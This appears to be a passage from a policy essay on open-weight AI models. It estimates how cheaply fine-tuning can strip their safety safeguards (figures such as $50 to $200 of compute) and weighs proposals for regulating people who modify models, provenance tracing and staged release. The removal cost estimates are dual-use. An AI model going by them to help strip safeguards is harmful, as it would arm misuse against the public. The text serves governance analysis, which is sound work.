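| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the model about 20 times as resistant as filtering documents alone. It did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject, but much less than to its knowledge of medicine. Overcoming the resistance still took very little compute. Training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, which one chip at the speed in the Commission's example would finish in under half a minute. The target was also easy to reach, since such a small model has little medical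 knowledge to begin with.

These studies appear to disagree about scale partly because they use different measures. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original tokens. Rathi and Radford also gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. The modifier's cost depends on the total compute needed to recover, which in the table's first column rises about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, even though its share of the original training falls to about a twelfth.

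### From one billion parameters to hundreds of billions

Each token costs more to process in a larger model, which raises the cost of modifying it, but other effects could lower that cost. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and may be better at working out missing facts from related ones. They are also trained on more data, so more dangerous text can get past the filter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as each Deep Ignorance model. If the same share of dangerous text escaped the filter, it would be trained on 60 times as much dangerous text. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

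The Effective Altruism Forum essay offers a simple formula for the cost of undoing a safeguard:

cost = known cost × (new size / known size)^k.

The exponent k describes how quickly the cost grows with model size. If k is 1, a model 100 times as large costs 100 times as much to change, so the cost would rise from $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters to $20,000 for one with 700 billion.

Computing also gets cheaper. The essay assumes that the cost falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year from hardware improvements alone, or about 4.2 with better algorithms. To keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to undo today at the slower rate, or $740,000 at the faster one. For the 700-billion-parameter model, k would have to be about 1.1 at the slower rate, or 1.8 at the faster one. The 4.2 figure may be too pessimistic, because it comes from the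 cost of training models from scratch, and fine-tuning may not get cheaper as quickly.

The published results give a rough idea of k. From the smallest to the largest model in Glarou and Jaggi's table, k is about 0.9 for filtering documents and 1.8 for suppression. In the protein study, it is between 1.2 and 1.5 for models with 150 million to 3 billion parameters. Suppression might therefore usefully protect large models if the trend continued. But that would require extrapolating from one billion parameters to 700 billion, and Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for their largest model than for the others.

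The design of current models makes such a projection even less certain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses only 49 billion of its parameters on each token. If 305 million tokens were enough to restore the missing knowledge in a filtered model of that design, retraining would take about seven times as much compute as it did for Deep Ignorance. At the price Maiwald and colleagues use, this would cost roughly $350, although the modifier would also need enough chips to hold the whole model.

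## Proposals for regulating people who modify models

Retraining even a carefully filtered open-weight model costs perhaps $50 to $200 in computing, so lawmakers cannot rely on technical safeguards alone. Current laws mostly don't cover people who modify models using little compute. Researchers have proposed several ways to cover them, though some argue against regulating them. Every proposal to regulate them depends on someone discovering the modification.

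### Counting compute differently

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes keeping compute thresholds but changing what counts towards them. The paper is mainly about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump has since revoked the order, but most of the paper's remedies would fit any compute threshold.

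| Way of staying below the threshold | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of an existing model | Not estimated | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one step or in total |
| Distillation and similar reuse of a trained model | Up to about 10 times | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
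| Adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76% | Cut the threshold to a half, or more cautiously to a fifth |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer | About 100 times | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it to the total |

The 15 per cent figure comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. In the version Pistillo and Villalobos use, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treat an improvement of less than about 2 per cent as possible chance, so they work out how much extra compute would produce 2 per cent:

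0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up to 15. By the same formula, the Commission's one-third rule corresponds to an improvement of about 4 per cent. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 15 per cent more compute means roughly 5 trillion more tokens and $2.4 million of computing, so the rule would still not apply to hobbyists or most companies.

Pistillo and Villalobos's formula measures average improvement over all kinds of text, so their rule should detect somebody who has in effect trained a new general model but would miss most people who add a single dangerous skill. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, became far better at mathematics after training that added well under 1 per cent to their compute. Pistillo and Villalobos concede in a footnote that one fine-tuning method drastically improved performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

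The distillation remedies are harder to apply. The examples behind the tenfold saving range from 60 per cent less compute to 50 times less. A regulator would also have to decide which models count as reused. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data included many web pages written by OpenAI's models. If that counted as reuse, the European threshold for V3 would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and so would the threshold for almost any model trained on the recent web. A rule covering every student of a large teacher would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to know about the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could train an "incognito" model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

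Counting the computation used on each answer makes little sense once the weights are public, because each user decides how long the model runs. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as a 10^26 model on one person's computer but not on another's. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a simpler rule, with a lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Developers could apply this rule before release, but it would cover gpt-oss-120b and probably most other recent open-weight models, so in practice it would lower the threshold for nearly everyone.

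### Modifiers or original developers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, focus more on who should have duties. They recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance now, and that any law regulating original developers require them to deal with the risks of later modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modified models kept causing enough harm despite these measures.

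Regulation starts with original developers because they are few and have money and expertise. Those who modify models range from students to multinationals, and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote their paper. Compliance also costs small firms proportionately more. A company that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model for $70 will give up the project or ignore the law rather than spend thousands of dollars on a safety assessment.

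Many of the duties that Williams and colleagues suggest for original developers depend on controlling access to the model. A developer might have to monitor fine-tuning, vet customers, or block modifications that use more than 10 per cent of the original compute. They accept that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. The practical ones mostly apply before release, and include testing likely modifications, leaving a safety margin for them, and warning modifiers about dangerous changes. If the original developer misses something, the regulator has no power over the person who exploits it. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that its own rules forbid.

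They therefore sketch a test for regulating some modifiers. It applies only if the original model is already regulated. The modifier must also have knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards, or have had some other reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks relevant to a high-risk field, or the use of a lot of compute, perhaps 10 per cent of the threshold for the original model. The modifier would have to register, and then show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that he had brought it under control.

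Williams and colleagues look for precedents in medicines, aircraft, chemicals and food, and do not discuss guns. Their best example is aviation, where anyone who modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate. The modifier has to show how the change affects the whole aircraft, and an extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. This is a sensible way to decide how much testing a change needs. It is less helpful on enforcement, because running an AI model in secret is much easier than flying an aircraft in secret.

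The two proposals produce very different results for four modifications, none of which makes anyone a provider under the Commission's current guidelines. The table shows the results if each proposal were adopted alongside the EU's existing threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Modification | Pistillo and Villalobos | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Kimi K3's safeguards | No new duties, because the added compute is tiny | Duties, if Kimi K3 is above 10^25 |
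| Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 2 trillion more tokens | Not counted, at 6% of the original | No duties, because the original is below 10^25 |
| Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | Covered if reuse lowers the threshold to 10^24 | No duties, because the Llama model is below 10^25 |
| Five companies in a row, each adding 30% to Kimi K2.5 | Covered from the third company on | No duties for the first three, possibly for the last two |

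The test that Williams and colleagues propose covers the cheapest and most obviously risky modification. However, it applies only to models that are already regulated, and most recent open-weight models are below the European threshold. The test also depends on what the modifier knew. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a modifier could do this without realising it.

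*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that modifiers check safety again after any fine-tuning, even if only with a few spot checks, and record which parts of the original safety documentation still apply. If this light testing were required, a modifier who ran the checks and saw that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests could no longer claim ignorance.

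### Keeping or dropping the compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts ability, and ability predicts risk, but each link is loose. Crossing a threshold should therefore trigger fairly light duties, such as notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for registration, which places little burden on developers and lets governments know which models exist. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate risk well.

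Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be a huge burden for a small correction. In 2024 this barely conflicted with the 15 per cent rule, because the most compute-heavy fine-tuning they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, used about 14 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The disagreement matters more now. By mid-2025 industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total compute, and the later training of Cursor's Composer 2 used at least a third as much compute as the original training.

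Heim and Koessler rely on the original tests to cover modified models. They want testers to fine-tune a model before judging it, and to test later versions periodically or when those versions amount to a new family of models. This could work well if one company makes all the versions, but when outsiders make them, nobody is responsible for noticing that a new family has appeared.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds will probably fail. No law gives a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over another number, and small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, for instance, easily outperforms BLOOM with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Fixed thresholds also catch more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which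 could overwhelm regulators. Hooker would use a threshold that adjusts automatically to select a set percentile of each year's models, and would judge models by an index of several measures.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism overlooks the limited purpose of a first filter. That is a fair answer for new models, but her index has an advantage for modified ones, because testers can measure a finished model's performance regardless of who made it. Her percentile would be harder to use. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, and if every version counted as a model, the top 1 per cent could consist largely of near-copies of one another.

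*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law should apply to large companies rather than to particular models. A company would be covered if, for example, it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research. Regulators would then not need to decide whether a model's compute total includes failed training runs or the generation of training data. Nearly all modifiers would be exempt, including a small team that added a dangerous skill to a powerful open model. The law would therefore depend on the original developer's precautions, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that an American regulator would struggle to supervise.

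### Should only added risk count?

Most people who modify open-weight models are doing something useful. A hospital can adapt a model without sending patient records to another company, and a university can fine-tune one for a language that commercial developers neglect. Supporters of open models argue that rules aimed at a few dangerous changes would mainly burden this work. Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", although they note that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm.

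*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting the release of weights misses the real problem, because fine-tuning can also strip safeguards from closed models that let customers fine-tune them. Researchers have done this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Closed models therefore need protection too, but their developers can withdraw an altered model and shut the customer's account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and cites a case in which removing them from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost less than $200 in computing.

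The most influential argument from supporters of open-source models is that regulators should count only the risk a release adds to what people can already do. On this view, a model adds very little risk if its abilities are already available cheaply elsewhere. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later.

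Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer and the maker of the GLM models, has now adopted a version of this argument. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well behind. Because open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, few releases would get the most intensive testing.

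They also argue that an open model should count as crossing a risk threshold at a lower level of ability, because nobody can monitor how people use it. This weakens the comparison with closed models. If a closed model can help with an attack but refuses to, and its developer watches for misuse, an attacker does not have that help in practice. The fair baseline is what an attacker could actually get from existing tools. Tse and colleagues also warn, as OpenAI did in its study of gpt-oss, that small additions accumulate over successive releases, and they ask developers to review the trend periodically. They give no figures for any of these judgements, and the framework is voluntary.

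The first person to publish a version of Kimi K3 without safeguards adds a good deal of risk, but the hundredth adds almost none because 99 similar versions are already available. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A rule that counted only added risk would excuse most of those people, and would give anyone planning the same thing a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Under the test that Williams and colleagues propose, every modifier could have duties if the original model was regulated.

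### Who can see a private fine-tune?

A person who fine-tunes a model on his own computer and keeps the result need not tell anyone, and nobody is likely to notice. If he rents chips, the cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips he uses and for how long. A modification that used a third of 10^25 FLOP would stand out because it takes about 1.9 million chip-hours, but a job that takes one day on one chip looks like thousands of others.

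Identity checks at data centres have therefore mostly targeted large customers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that the checks in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to customers using enough compute to train a covered model. A threshold low enough to catch a $50 fine-tune would cover almost every customer, and the cloud company would still have to inspect the data to learn what the customer was teaching the model. According to Heim and Koessler, one advantage of compute thresholds is that cloud companies can verify them without seeing such data.

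Chip sellers know even less, because they deal with a buyer once and do not see what the buyer runs. Chips could in principle hold keys, so that a protected model would run or accept changes only with authorisation. Tse and colleagues mention this idea but say nobody has demonstrated it for the most advanced models. Requiring users to get permission to change a model would also take away much of what makes it open.

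Hosting sites are the most promising checkpoint because people publish modified models there. Sites could ask uploaders to name the original model, test popular versions for missing safeguards, and remove the worst. Tse and colleagues regard these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. A host would not stop a skilled team from modifying a model for its own use, but it could make modified models harder to find for the much larger number of people who can download a model but not retrain one.

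Companies that host models could do more about the largest ones. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most who want a modified version will have to rent access from a hosting company, which can see requests and refuse customers much as a closed developer can. This check is far weaker for a model that fits on a home computer.

### Tracing a derivative to its source

Modified models often pass through several parties and several countries. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from EU food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and whom it supplied next. A modifier can easily record where a model came from, but not where it went if anyone can download it anonymously. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a record of a model's heritage that each modifier would extend.

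For models without honest records, Tse and colleagues describe several technical methods.

- **Comparing weights.** Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so an investigator can often infer which published model a derivative came from.
- **Marking weights.** The original developer hides a pattern in the weights that is meant to survive modification.
- **Fingerprinting behaviour.** The developer trains the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, then tries the prompt on suspected copies.
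- **Watermarking output.** The model's text carries a statistical pattern, which can link a harmful message to the model that wrote it.

A determined modifier can defeat all of these. Comparing weights would also fail to identify the teacher of a distilled model. Even a successful trace leads only to the original model, whose developer the regulator usually knows already, and does not reveal who made the change.

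Licence restrictions on how a model is used also often disappear when people upload modified versions, according to Tse and colleagues. A later user may never see the original developer's ban on dangerous modifications, and the developer may not know whom to sue.

### After copies have spread

A host can delete a dangerous model, but people who downloaded it keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. Deletion is still worthwhile if it happens early or if the model is so large that few people have stored it. A recall order from the Commission would mainly stop companies that obey it from distributing the model further.

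Tse and colleagues accept that once an open model proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from outside the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, but they take time and money and protect only against harms that somebody has prepared for.

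The alternative is for developers to delay releasing the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would release GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could be misused. Selected security partners evaluated it first, then other users got access through Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders a chance to prepare and let Z.ai change its mind at any point before it published the weights. It did not remove the danger, since GLM-5.3 was the model in Epoch AI's October example of working attacks on Firefox.
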